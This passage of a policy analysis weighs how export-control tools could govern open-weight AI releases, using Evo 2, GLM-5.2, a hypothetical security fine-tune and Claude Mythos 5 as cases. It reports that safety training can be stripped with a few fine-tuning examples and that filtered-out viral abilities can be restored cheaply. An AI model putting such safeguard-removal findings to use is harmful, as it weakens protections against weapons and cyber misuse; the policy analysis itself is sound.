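| Enumerated entry | An item that somebody can identify, then a recipient | The identification, if somebody tests the model before release |
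| Catch-all control | An identified recipient, and time to stop the sale | Nothing, unless the control depends on what the developer knows about the model |
| Published exemption | None of the four | An exemption for the release itself |

### A threshold can start an inquiry

A compute threshold is the easiest list feature to carry over to a release rule, because a developer knows how much compute it used well before it publishes a model. But a fixed threshold would become outdated in a way the old computer limits did not. Those limits were set in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), and officials only had to keep raising them as commercial computers got faster. With AI models, cheaper computing pushes harmless models above a fixed threshold, while better training methods bring dangerous ones below it. Suppose some dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to reach this year,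 the threshold is set there, and researchers halve the compute needed every year. In two years a developer could reach that ability with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the threshold. Raising the threshold, as officials did for computers, would let more dangerous models through, and lowering it would cover more harmless ones.

The EU's AI Act already uses a compute threshold, though not to determine who may publish a model. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and it gives the developer extra duties. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, thinks such thresholds work well for assigning obligations to the developers of the largest models. They give regulators much less control over smaller models that people download, adapt and run on their own computers.

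In export control, a threshold also only decided who had to apply, and officials then reviewed the customer. With an open release, officials make one decision for the whole world, so they can't approve it for a hospital and refuse it for a missile factory. A flat ban above the threshold would treat a weather model and a chemistry assistant alike if they took the same amount of computing. The threshold makes more sense as a trigger for a closer examination of the model.

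### A named hazard needs a test

An enumerated entry could name particular models or particular abilities. A list of named models would come too late, since officials can't name a model before they know it exists, and listing it achieves little once its weights are public. A developer could also publish a slightly altered version under another name. The Australia Group avoids this problem with viruses by covering modified and synthetic versions, but a laboratory can compare a virus with a known genome, and there is no comparable reference for an unfamiliar file of model weights.

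A list entry that names an ability is more promising. It might cover any model that gives someone without laboratory training substantial help in producing a pathogen on the Australia Group's list. The American AI Security Act, a bill two House members introduced on 10 November 2026, takes a broadly similar approach. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, government reviewers would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

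Someone then has to decide which version of the model to test. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but downloaders can undo that training. Testers who test the model as shipped would therefore learn mainly how well it refuses. They would have to remove the refusals first, and perhaps train the model further on the hazardous subject, because a determined user would do both. This further training has no natural limit, and a well-funded weapons programme could do far more of it than a student could, so the entry would have to set a budget for testers, in money or computing operations.

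An ability list can still miss hazards, because drafters may not have thought of them or testers may fail to draw out an ability that a user finds a month later. Export lists have the same weakness, but members can correct it for later shipments. When the Australia Group added four marine toxins in 2022, the entry could cover every later shipment of them. If officials add an ability to a release list after a developer has posted a model that has it, the addition affects only later models.

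The intrusion software entries cover tools that both penetration testers and criminals use, so the United States made an exception that depends on the buyer and the buyer's country. An open-release rule can't sort users this way. Officials would have to decide whether an ability does more good than harm across everyone who might download the model, which is a much broader judgement than a licensing officer normally makes.

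### A catch-all without a customer

Of the list features, catch-all controls depend most on the recipient. The American test counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. Applied literally to open weights, it doesn't work. The developer of a popular model can be almost certain that a million downloaders will include some military laboratory or criminal, without knowing which ones. Either every popular release needs a licence, or none does because the developer doesn't know of any particular forbidden use.

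A catch-all could instead depend on what the developer knows about the model. A company would need permission to publish if its own tests, or a warning from outside researchers, showed that the model gave serious help with a weapon. The rule would still have the advantage of covering dangers nobody has put on a list. If a company's testers discovered that a model intended for designing crop sprays was also very good at designing nerve agents, the company would have to stop the release and tell officials, even if no threshold or named ability covered the model.

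A catch-all that depends on what developers know could lead companies to stop testing their models. Export law partly addresses this problem by letting officials treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but they usually do so when a seller has ignored a red flag. A developer that hadn't tested its model could honestly say it had seen no red flags. The catch-all would therefore need a duty to test, probably only for models above some compute threshold so that it didn't apply to students and hobbyists.

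Is-informed letters could carry over with little change, provided that officials hear about a release in time to tell the developer that it needs a licence to post the model. After publication, a letter could only stop updates or later versions. Letters also work best when only a few companies need to receive them. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to figures Gomes cites, and officials could not write to everyone who posts an adapted model.

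### The exemption would cover the release itself

A rule against posting certain weights would have no effect if it exempted all posted weights. The exemption was not a problem for ECCN 4E091 because the bureau wanted that entry to cover private transfers. A release rule would need either an exception to the exemption for weights, like the existing one for gun files, or a statute separate from export control law.

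Drafters could still keep much of the exemption. One reason for it is that officials can do little about a file that thousands of people already have, but that reason doesn't cover a model's first release. A rule could therefore require developers to get permission before releasing a model's weights for the first time, and exempt weights that are already available. A researcher could repost a Chinese company's published model, and papers about how models work would stay exempt. The rule would also need a clause to stop American companies from evading it by having a foreign partner post the file first.

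Models built on published models are harder to write rules for. Entry 4E091 exempted them if the additional training stayed below a set number of operations. That threshold works reasonably well for catching large gains in general ability, which usually take a lot of computing, but badly for catching the removal of safeguards, which takes almost none.

The constitutional question from the encryption cases also remains open. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any regime that licenses them should include First Amendment protections anyway. This seems sensible, because the protections would burden the government fairly little and a court might require them. The appeals judges in Bernstein's case objected to vague criteria, open-ended delay and the lack of court review. The American AI Security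 Act would at least deal with delay by giving reviewers 30 days, which they could extend by another 30, and letting the developer go ahead if the government did not finish in time.

### Staged and gated access

A developer can share a model without posting its weights for everyone, either by giving the weights to named laboratories under contract or by offering selected partners access over the internet, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Unlike public release, both arrangements have identified recipients, so officials could apply a catch-all control or check a list of suspect organisations in the usual way.

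A developer can fully revoke access to a model only if it keeps the weights to itself. A university that holds a copy under contract can promise to delete it, but the developer will have trouble checking that it did, and a single careless employee can make a gated release public.

Gating also removes most of what makes open weights useful to people without connections. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check their users' identities, "destroying the core of open access", while doing little about domestic misuse. A doctoral student in Nairobi can now download a model in an afternoon. Under a gated system she would have to apply, and someone would have to assess her application along with thousands of others. The argument is strong against gating every open model but weaker against a rule that gates only a few of the most capable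 ones.

Staging means releasing a model in steps, so that a developer can learn something before the irreversible step. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, put its Kimi K3 model online on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July, according to the National Law Review. That gave outsiders eleven days to test the model while Moonshot could still withhold the weights. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a similar voluntary arrangement. According to MeriTalk, agencies were to develop a framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Under the order, the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used other powers to require a licence for Anthropic's models.

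Staging a release gives officials several chances to stop it, but they still have to make the last decision, whether to publish the weights, without knowing who the users will be.

### Making weights harder to misuse

Developers could also try to publish weights that are useful for ordinary work but hard to adapt for harm. If this worked well, officials would need to worry less about who had them.

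The evidence so far suggests that safeguards are easy to remove. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues broke a model's safety training by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. He also cites a 2025 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that current methods of preventing tampering are insufficient and that a few dozen training examples can remove safeguards within minutes.

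Unlike the publisher of an open model, a closed developer can inspect the training examples a customer sends, refuse them, or stop offering fine-tuning. Gomes underrates this difference when he concludes that restricting open weights leaves the more fundamental weakness untouched. His evidence is that Qi and colleagues also broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune over the internet.

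Weak safeguards may still have some value. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, assumes that sophisticated users will strip default safeguards but that the defaults can deter casual users, while causing legitimate users some inconvenience. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a user would have to teach the model the subject rather than just remove its safeguards. This would probably hold up better than refusals against someone with little expertise. It would do less against a weapons programme, which could supply the material itself.

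*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, argues that technical safeguards could make open weights safer in combination with new standards and better preparation by society. Gomes proposes putting the safeguards in hardware instead. Chips would prove what kind of work they were doing, and unverified work could use only limited computing power. This would give officials some control over how people used a model even after its release.

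The hardware scheme would restore a little of the power to revoke, but it has two large gaps. Gomes acknowledges that chips already in use lack the features it needs. He also notes that people can run compressed versions of open models on consumer hardware, with no cloud company to monitor them. The scheme would do most to control the largest models and least to control the small ones that his objection to compute thresholds is about.

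### How far behind the open models are

Foreign availability determines how long a release rule can delay public access to a model's capabilities. If the United States stops a company from publishing a model, the world gets a comparable one when someone the rule doesn't cover publishes it. The leading open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so the relevant figure is how far they trail the best closed American models.

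According to the National Law Review, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in May 2026 that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. Barry, in the research group Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at cybersecurity and found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was the best open model and scored where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier.

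Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Mozilla estimated a lag of three to six months in September. The gap may since have widened to as much as nine months.

| Source of the estimate | Models | Lag behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
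| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models in general | 3 to 6 months |
| Later press estimate | Chinese models | Up to 9 months |

These figures come from different tests, so the range is more reliable than any single number. An average lag can also hide a larger gap in one dangerous skill, such as exploiting browser flaws, where Kimi K3 did far worse than the best closed models.

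On these figures, a rule that kept the best American models from open release would delay open access to each new level of ability by roughly six to nine months. But the companies that make those models don't publish their weights. In practice, an American rule would apply to the American companies that do, and its effect would depend on how their models compare with those Chinese companies release openly. CAISI described GLM-5.2 as "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" when it came out in June 2026. An American rule in force that month would mostly have withheld models weaker than one anybody could already download. It would have mattered for specialised models, such as one for designing proteins, or if a leading American company had decided to publish its best model.

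The gap also depends partly on other American controls. Tom's Hardware links the wider gap to tighter rules on renting chips in Asian data centres and to new defences against *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It also reports that Z.ai allegedly delayed its releases for lack of advanced chips. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that three American agencies, including the FBI, said on 8 September that Chinese developers had used distillation to extract abilities from American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that distillation explains their progress. If the agencies are right, foreign rivals can benefit even from a model whose weights never leave the company, so restricting publication would close only one of several routes.

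Chip controls and defences against distillation could make a release rule more worthwhile, because suppliers who can't build a comparable model can't release one. Nobody has settled how long a lead the rule would need. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, and thinks much of the remaining worry is psychological. If a release rule didn't state the lead required, officials could argue at any time that the current lead was too short.

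### Whom withholding delays

The seven-month lag is an average, and some people wait longer than others. A state intelligence agency may steal the weights of a closed model, distil it or buy access through intermediaries. A hospital's two-person security team can do none of these things and waits for someone to release a comparable model. Commey models this difference mathematically and compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with almost none.

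In Commey's model, each group finds a substitute for a withheld AI model at a constant rate of λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Because immediate release would give everyone the ability, that chance is also how much release adds to the group's expected ability at that date. The figures below use his baseline rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. He suggests that the rate is near zero for opportunistic attackers, who have little skill or money.

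| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one after a year without release | What immediate release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | About 0% | About 100 points |

Withholding therefore gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster. This supports the claim that restrictions mainly hurt the law-abiding, but the claim doesn't follow automatically, because release adds the most for people with no other route, as the last row shows.

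The result depends on how much harm opportunists do. Commey compares the value of what defenders gain with the harm from what both kinds of attacker gain, plus a penalty because nobody can undo a release. Suppose, for simplicity, that this penalty is zero and that a given gain in ability does as much good with defenders as it does harm with sophisticated adversaries. On the baseline rates and a one-year horizon, release then does more good than harm only if the same gain does less than about 11 percent as much harm with opportunists as with sophisticated adversaries. That might be true of some computer attacks, where defenders can patch quickly and amateurs make mistakes. It is hard to believe of a model that helps an amateur grow a dangerous virus, because a single success could kill a great many people and defenders would gain little.

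In Commey's model, early access gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before public release. If defenders need six months on average and adversaries find substitutes at the baseline rate, a one-month window succeeds about 15 percent of the time, a six-month window about 52 percent and a one-year window about 64 percent. Even an unlimited window would succeed only 68 percent of the time, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first. Short windows are useful mainly to defenders who can act within weeks.

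These rates are assumptions, not measurements. Commey finds that each of the four policies is best for some plausible-looking values, and that how often each one is best depends strongly on the ranges he chooses. So a reviewer can't use the model to decide whether to publish a given system, but can use it to identify what to estimate: how long each group would take to get a substitute for the specific ability, how many new people public access would equip, and how fast defenders could use the head start.

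### Who would control open weights, and who would not

Some of the restrictions American politicians have proposed would examine models before release, which is when an open-release rule would have to act, and would do so without a country-by-country export licence. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, introduced the American AI Security Act with the Republican Mike Lawler. Developers of covered models would have to give the National Security Agency access before the first release, and could generally deploy them only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer believes that voluntary testing can't replace government review, and that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe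 models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Other proposals target Chinese models that Americans download. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. According to a September article in Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called sanctions "on the table". These measures would be more like import restrictions. They might reduce the risk that a Chinese model contains hidden flaws or that American firms come to depend on it, but they wouldn't stop anyone from obtaining a dangerous ability.

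Industry has mostly opposed broad restrictions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against them, and Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the Business Software Alliance made a similar appeal in December, citing lower costs across many industries. The cost argument is well supported. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, describes a congressional report that found American models could cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text as Chinese ones. In August, 60 percent of the American requests passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Software companies that save money this way have a financial interest in open models, as does Nvidia, which sells the chips people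 run them on.

The main strategic argument against restrictions is that those users would go elsewhere. Another article in Just Security argues that ending American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would move the rest of the world onto Chinese models. Most governments, universities and small firms can't train an advanced model, so they'll build on whatever they can download. Gomes adds that restriction may push users towards channels that nobody can monitor. His evidence is indirect. It includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools. Neither shows what people do when a developer withholds weights.

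Some in Congress want to compete instead. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Uren thinks the United States should build up its own open-weight models because firms will otherwise keep turning to China. The government could both promote and review open releases, but the review would probably discourage some of the companies that the promotion was meant to attract.

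Open weights also face an economic objection that has little to do with weapons. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, has argued that they are "inherently decelerationist" because free models discourage companies from investing in better ones. The International Center for Law & Economics rejects this and wants a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools spread widely. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) makes a version of the same argument, saying that free models are little threat to investment if customers keep paying for the best ones, and that if customers switch, the best models weren't worth the price. The dispute matters little for a release rule, because even if Ball is right, a loss of investment is no reason to forbid publishing a model that can't hurt anyone.

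Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should not be exempt from duties to reduce risk. This is more persuasive than a general ban or a general exemption, because a hazard test can apply before release whether the weights will be open or closed. The duty is harder for open developers to meet, since they can't rely on monitoring users or closing accounts after release.

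The American AI Security Act would also require a review when a developer deploys a covered model after substantial modifications. Training a published model on a few dozen examples to remove its refusals would probably not count as a substantial modification, and the hobbyist who did it might not be in the United States. Reviewers would therefore have to consider such changes before the first release.

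## How four AI models would be sorted by each kind of entry

Four cases show how much the choice of release criteria can change which models developers could publish. Anyone can download the first two, Evo 2, a specialised model of DNA, and GLM-5.2, a general-purpose Chinese model. The third is a hypothetical variant of GLM-5.2 that a small firm has trained further for computer security work, and it represents the many models that people build on published weights. The fourth, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, is closed.

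### Evo 2

The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, built Evo 2 with Stanford, Nvidia and others. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes a 40-billion-parameter model trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The model estimates how likely a sequence is to occur in nature, so a biologist can compare a gene with and without a mutation to judge whether the mutation is harmful. A classifier built on it did very well at sorting variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Evo 2 can also write new DNA as long as a small yeast chromosome. Training took about 2.25 × 10^24 operations, and the weights, code and training data are public under an open-source licence.

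Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants) out of its training data because they did not want a public model to help anyone design a human virus. The exclusion worked in their own tests. Evo 2's scores had no correlation with how well mutated proteins from human viruses functioned, and when testers tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were effectively random. Brixi and colleagues warned, however, that further training might undo the exclusion.

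Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured how much further training this takes for protein models. They trained models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the data. Leaving out the viral proteins made the models worse at modelling viruses, hardly affected their results on other proteins, and had more effect on larger models. The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins. The largest model (3 billion parameters) recovered after 1.4 to 2.4 × 10^19 operations, which would cost $47 to $79 in rented chip time.

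Evo 2 is larger and works on DNA, so recovery would cost a different amount. Between the two largest protein models, the cost grew roughly in proportion to size. If that trend held up to 40 billion parameters, recovery would cost around $600 to $1,050, but this is a rough extrapolation. Maiwald and colleagues also cite an experiment by Black and colleagues, who trained Evo 2 on some of the viruses its developers had excluded and improved some of its dual-use abilities. Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done if its developers had included the viruses from the start.

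### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets people modify the weights, sell the result and pass it on. The best basis for estimating its training compute is GLM-5, an earlier model in the series. According to XAGI Labs, GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion for each token, and it was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. Only the parameters in use count, so GLM-5's training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (2.85 × 10^13), or about 7 × 10^24 operations.

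GLM-5.2 is about the same size, at 750 billion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Z.ai may have trained it for longer, but reaching 10^26 would have taken more than thirteen times as much computing.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that the model probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release, about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved writing exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI graded whether the model answered and how fully, not whether the answers were correct.

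### A security variant of GLM-5.2

The hypothetical firm downloads GLM-5.2, trains it on ten billion tokens of solved hacking exercises and posts the result for penetration testers to use. By the same formula, the training takes 2.4 × 10^21 operations, about 0.04 percent of the estimate for the original model. It would cost roughly $8,000 at the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume, though the model's size would probably raise the cost.

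Companies do build products this way. Willison (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, though with much more additional training. The nearest real case in security is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai trained specifically for security skills. But GLM-5.3 is a different, smaller model with 320 billion parameters, not a light revision of GLM-5.2.

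### Claude Mythos 5

Mythos 5 probably took more than 10^26 operations to train, but nobody outside Anthropic can check. A commenter in *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* put the model's effective size at fourteen times that of Kimi K3, after several adjustments that the commenter marked "maybe". Anthropic's spending is indirect evidence of a large training run. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, the company spent over ten times more on compute in one year than two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, combined, though that money also paid for experiments and for serving customers.

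Its hacking ability is better documented, at least for related models. On ExploitBench, the test built on 41 browser flaws, CAISI scored an earlier version, Mythos Preview, at 57 percent and GLM-5.2 at 21 percent.

### Five rules and an exemption

Suppose a government considered each of these rules separately. A developer would need permission to publish a model's weights in the following cases:

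- *Threshold.* Training took 10^26 or more operations.
- *Virus entry.* The model can predict how mutations affect a virus on the Australia Group's list, after testers have spent up to $20,000 training it further.
- *Exploit entry.* The model, as its developer supplies it but without any outside filters, can run any code it likes by exploiting at least one of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench.
- *Function entry.* The developer specially designed the model to write biological sequences or to exploit software.
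- *Developer's knowledge.* Before release, the developer's own tests or an outside warning show that the model gives serious help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack.

The table shows whether each developer would have needed permission on the day before release, and its last row adds the published exemption. For Mythos 5, it assumes that Anthropic wanted to publish the weights.

| Rule | Evo 2 | GLM-5.2 | Security variant | Mythos 5 |
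|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | No | Probably not | Probably not | Uncertain, probably yes |
| Virus entry | Probably yes | Uncertain, probably not | Uncertain, probably not | Uncertain |
| Exploit entry | No | Probably not | Uncertain | Probably yes |
| Function entry | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Developer's knowledge | Probably not | Uncertain | Probably yes | Probably yes |
| Published exemption, if it applied | Exempt once posted | Exempt once posted | Exempt once posted | Exempt only if posted |

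None of the rules clearly covers GLM-5.2, although CAISI thought it was probably the strongest open model of its time. The other three models would each need permission under at least two rules, though some of those classifications are only probable.

### Lowering the threshold to reach Evo 2

A government would have to lower its compute threshold from 10^26 operations to about 2 × 10^24 to cover Evo 2, and that would also cover many ordinary models. Brixi and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek V3, a general-purpose Chinese model, took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and that the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 took 3.6 × 10^25. As of 2026, newer models that anyone can download have overtaken both.

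The alternative is a separate, lower threshold for biology. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set the reporting threshold for biological sequence models at 10^23 operations, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. Evo 2's training used more than twenty times that many. But the largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained used 315 billion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10^21 operations, and it could still regain its ability with viruses for under $80 despite being far below that threshold.

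To set a separate threshold, officials would also have to define a biological model, so they would be writing a function-based entry with a numerical limit. They would have to decide, for instance, whether a chatbot trained on many genetics papers counted.

A compute threshold also doesn't distinguish a model from a version given a little further training. The security variant and GLM-5.2 have nearly identical total training compute, and the extra training would have fallen well within the allowance for models built on published weights in the old US entry, ECCN 4E091.

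### Two ways to describe a biological danger

The virus entry would probably restrict Evo 2 but not GLM-5.2, even though GLM-5.2 is the one that answers sensitive questions about biology, because the entry describes a skill with sequences and a general chatbot is a poor tool for that. If the entry instead covered any model that gave a person without laboratory training substantial help in producing a pathogen, it might restrict GLM-5.2 but not Evo 2. Evo 2 outputs strings of letters, which an amateur could not do much with, while a chatbot can explain a procedure and answer follow-up questions.

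Neither wording is obviously better, because they concern different people. A skilled team might gain more from a model that predicts which mutations a virus can tolerate, and a lone amateur from one that explains things patiently. The evidence for both dangers is incomplete. *From prompts to genomes* reports that genome language models have produced working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, but cautions that a plausible genome does not necessarily work. CAISI's biology test did not check whether GLM-5.2's answers were right.

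The result for Evo 2 depends largely on the budget for further training. If testers examined the model only as published, the virus entry wouldn't apply, because excluding viral data worked. The entry probably would apply if testers could spend about a thousand dollars on further training, which is a small sum for a laboratory and not much for a determined individual. The user would still need suitable viral data and some skill in training models. Maiwald and colleagues also found that recovering viral capabilities slightly worsened their models' results on other proteins.

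Testers would also need a standard for success. They could compare each protein model with its unfiltered twin, because Maiwald and colleagues trained both, but Evo 2 has no twin. The comparison can also mislead. On the family of viruses that includes influenza, filtering made almost no difference to the largest protein model's predictions, so the filtered model would have matched its twin without any further training. An absolute score would avoid this problem, but officials would have to choose the number.

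*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) offers one design for such a test. It trains a smaller version of Evo 2 on the missing kinds of virus and compares the model's results before and after on three tasks: modelling viral sequences, predicting the effects of mutations, and predicting virulence, which is how severely a virus harms its host. An entry based on virulence could sort the model differently from one based on the effects of mutations.

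### Where to draw a line for hacking

The exploit entry would stop the strongest closed models and probably leave GLM-5.2 unrestricted, but this result depends heavily on what officials count as dangerous. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored higher on ExploitBench than GLM-5.2 but never managed to run arbitrary code, so the exploit entry would have let Moonshot publish it.

In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 also had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. An entry for "completes a network attack unaided" would have covered Kimi K3. The evaluators pointed out that the simulated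 network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate path for the attacker, so success there is weaker evidence of real-world ability than it sounds.

Commey similarly points out that one model can replace another at finding flaws without replacing it at intrusion. UK AISI tests narrow skills and whole attacks separately. A government that listed only one of these abilities would miss models that were good only at the other.

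A score threshold would also need a fixed way of running the test. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24 percent in the joint evaluation. An entry set at 22 percent would have stopped the model under the joint evaluation but not under CAISI's own.

How the security variant would be sorted is uncertain because nobody has tested it. Ten billion tokens of hacking exercises might teach GLM-5.2 to finish the exploits it now leaves incomplete, or might only make it quicker at what it can already do. The effect of teaching a model a new skill is harder to predict than the effect of removing its refusals. If the exploit entry allowed testers the same $20,000 as the virus entry, they could do much of the firm's training themselves, and GLM-5.2 and the security variant would probably get the same answer. Testing models after further training puts more of the responsibility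 on Z.ai, while testing them as supplied treats the firm as the source of the danger.

### What a model is designed for

The function entry would cover the security variant as soon as the firm decided what it was for, even if the training had hardly improved it. It would not cover Mythos 5, which is much better at hacking, because Anthropic made that model for general use. Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public, has the same underlying model, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic specially designed Mythos 5 for exploits. In the 2020 control on satellite-image software, the phrase "specially designed" similarly left general toolkits uncontrolled.

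The entry would cover Evo 2 for the opposite reason, because it is a specialised tool with mostly harmless users. Leaving the viruses out of its training data would not exempt it, since the entry concerns what the model does, whatever the organism. Officials could exempt models trained without viral data, but Maiwald and colleagues' results suggest that such an exemption would be easy to abuse. A developer could publish a filtered model, and someone else could publish a version with the missing ability restored a week later.

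A stated purpose reveals little about a general model. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* page, for example, advertises long programming sessions, research reports, video editing and chip design. None of these uses would put the model under the function entry, but the skills that let it work through a large body of code are close to those an attacker needs.

### What developers knew, and when

A catch-all based on what the developer knows would have worked best for models whose makers tested them for dangerous abilities. Anthropic knew how good Mythos 5 was at hacking before it offered the model to anyone. Brixi and colleagues tested Evo 2 for viral abilities and found almost none, so they could honestly have reported a safe result, though they knew that further training might change it. Whether that counts as knowledge depends on how a government words the rule. The American catch-alls count awareness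 of a high probability, and Evo 2's developers had described only a possibility.

The answer for GLM-5.2 is uncertain for a different reason. CAISI found that Z.ai had published no results on the model's hacking ability or safeguards. The company may or may not have tested these privately. CAISI's report came out on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai posted the weights, so its findings could have supported only a control on later versions.

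Z.ai acted differently two months later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company announced it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of further testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the model's test scores, had vetted security partners evaluate it, and then released the weights under the MIT licence. A catch-all would have applied as soon as Z.ai made its announcement. The company would have needed permission to release the weights, and officials, not Z.ai, would have decided whether two weeks of testing was enough.

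American officials could not have enforced such a rule against a company in Beijing, and a Chinese catch-all would have depended on how Chinese officials judged the risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen a more lasting restriction by requiring organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

### The exemption and the order of release

If a rule kept the current published exemption, the rest of the table would matter only for Mythos 5. Licence terms would rarely change this. GLM-5.2's weights are clearly public because its MIT licence lets anyone redistribute them. Kimi K3's status is a little less clear. Moonshot calls its terms the "Kimi K3 License", while *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) describes them as a modified MIT licence. Officials would have to read the terms to see whether they restrict redistribution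 or only use.

The narrower exemption would cover only weights that are already public, so Evo 2 and GLM-5.2 would be exempt now. The security variant would not be, because its weights are new, although it differs from GLM-5.2 by a few thousand dollars' worth of training. The firm would have to ask permission to post its variant, while anyone who wanted the same abilities could download GLM-5.2 and the hacking exercises and do the training privately.
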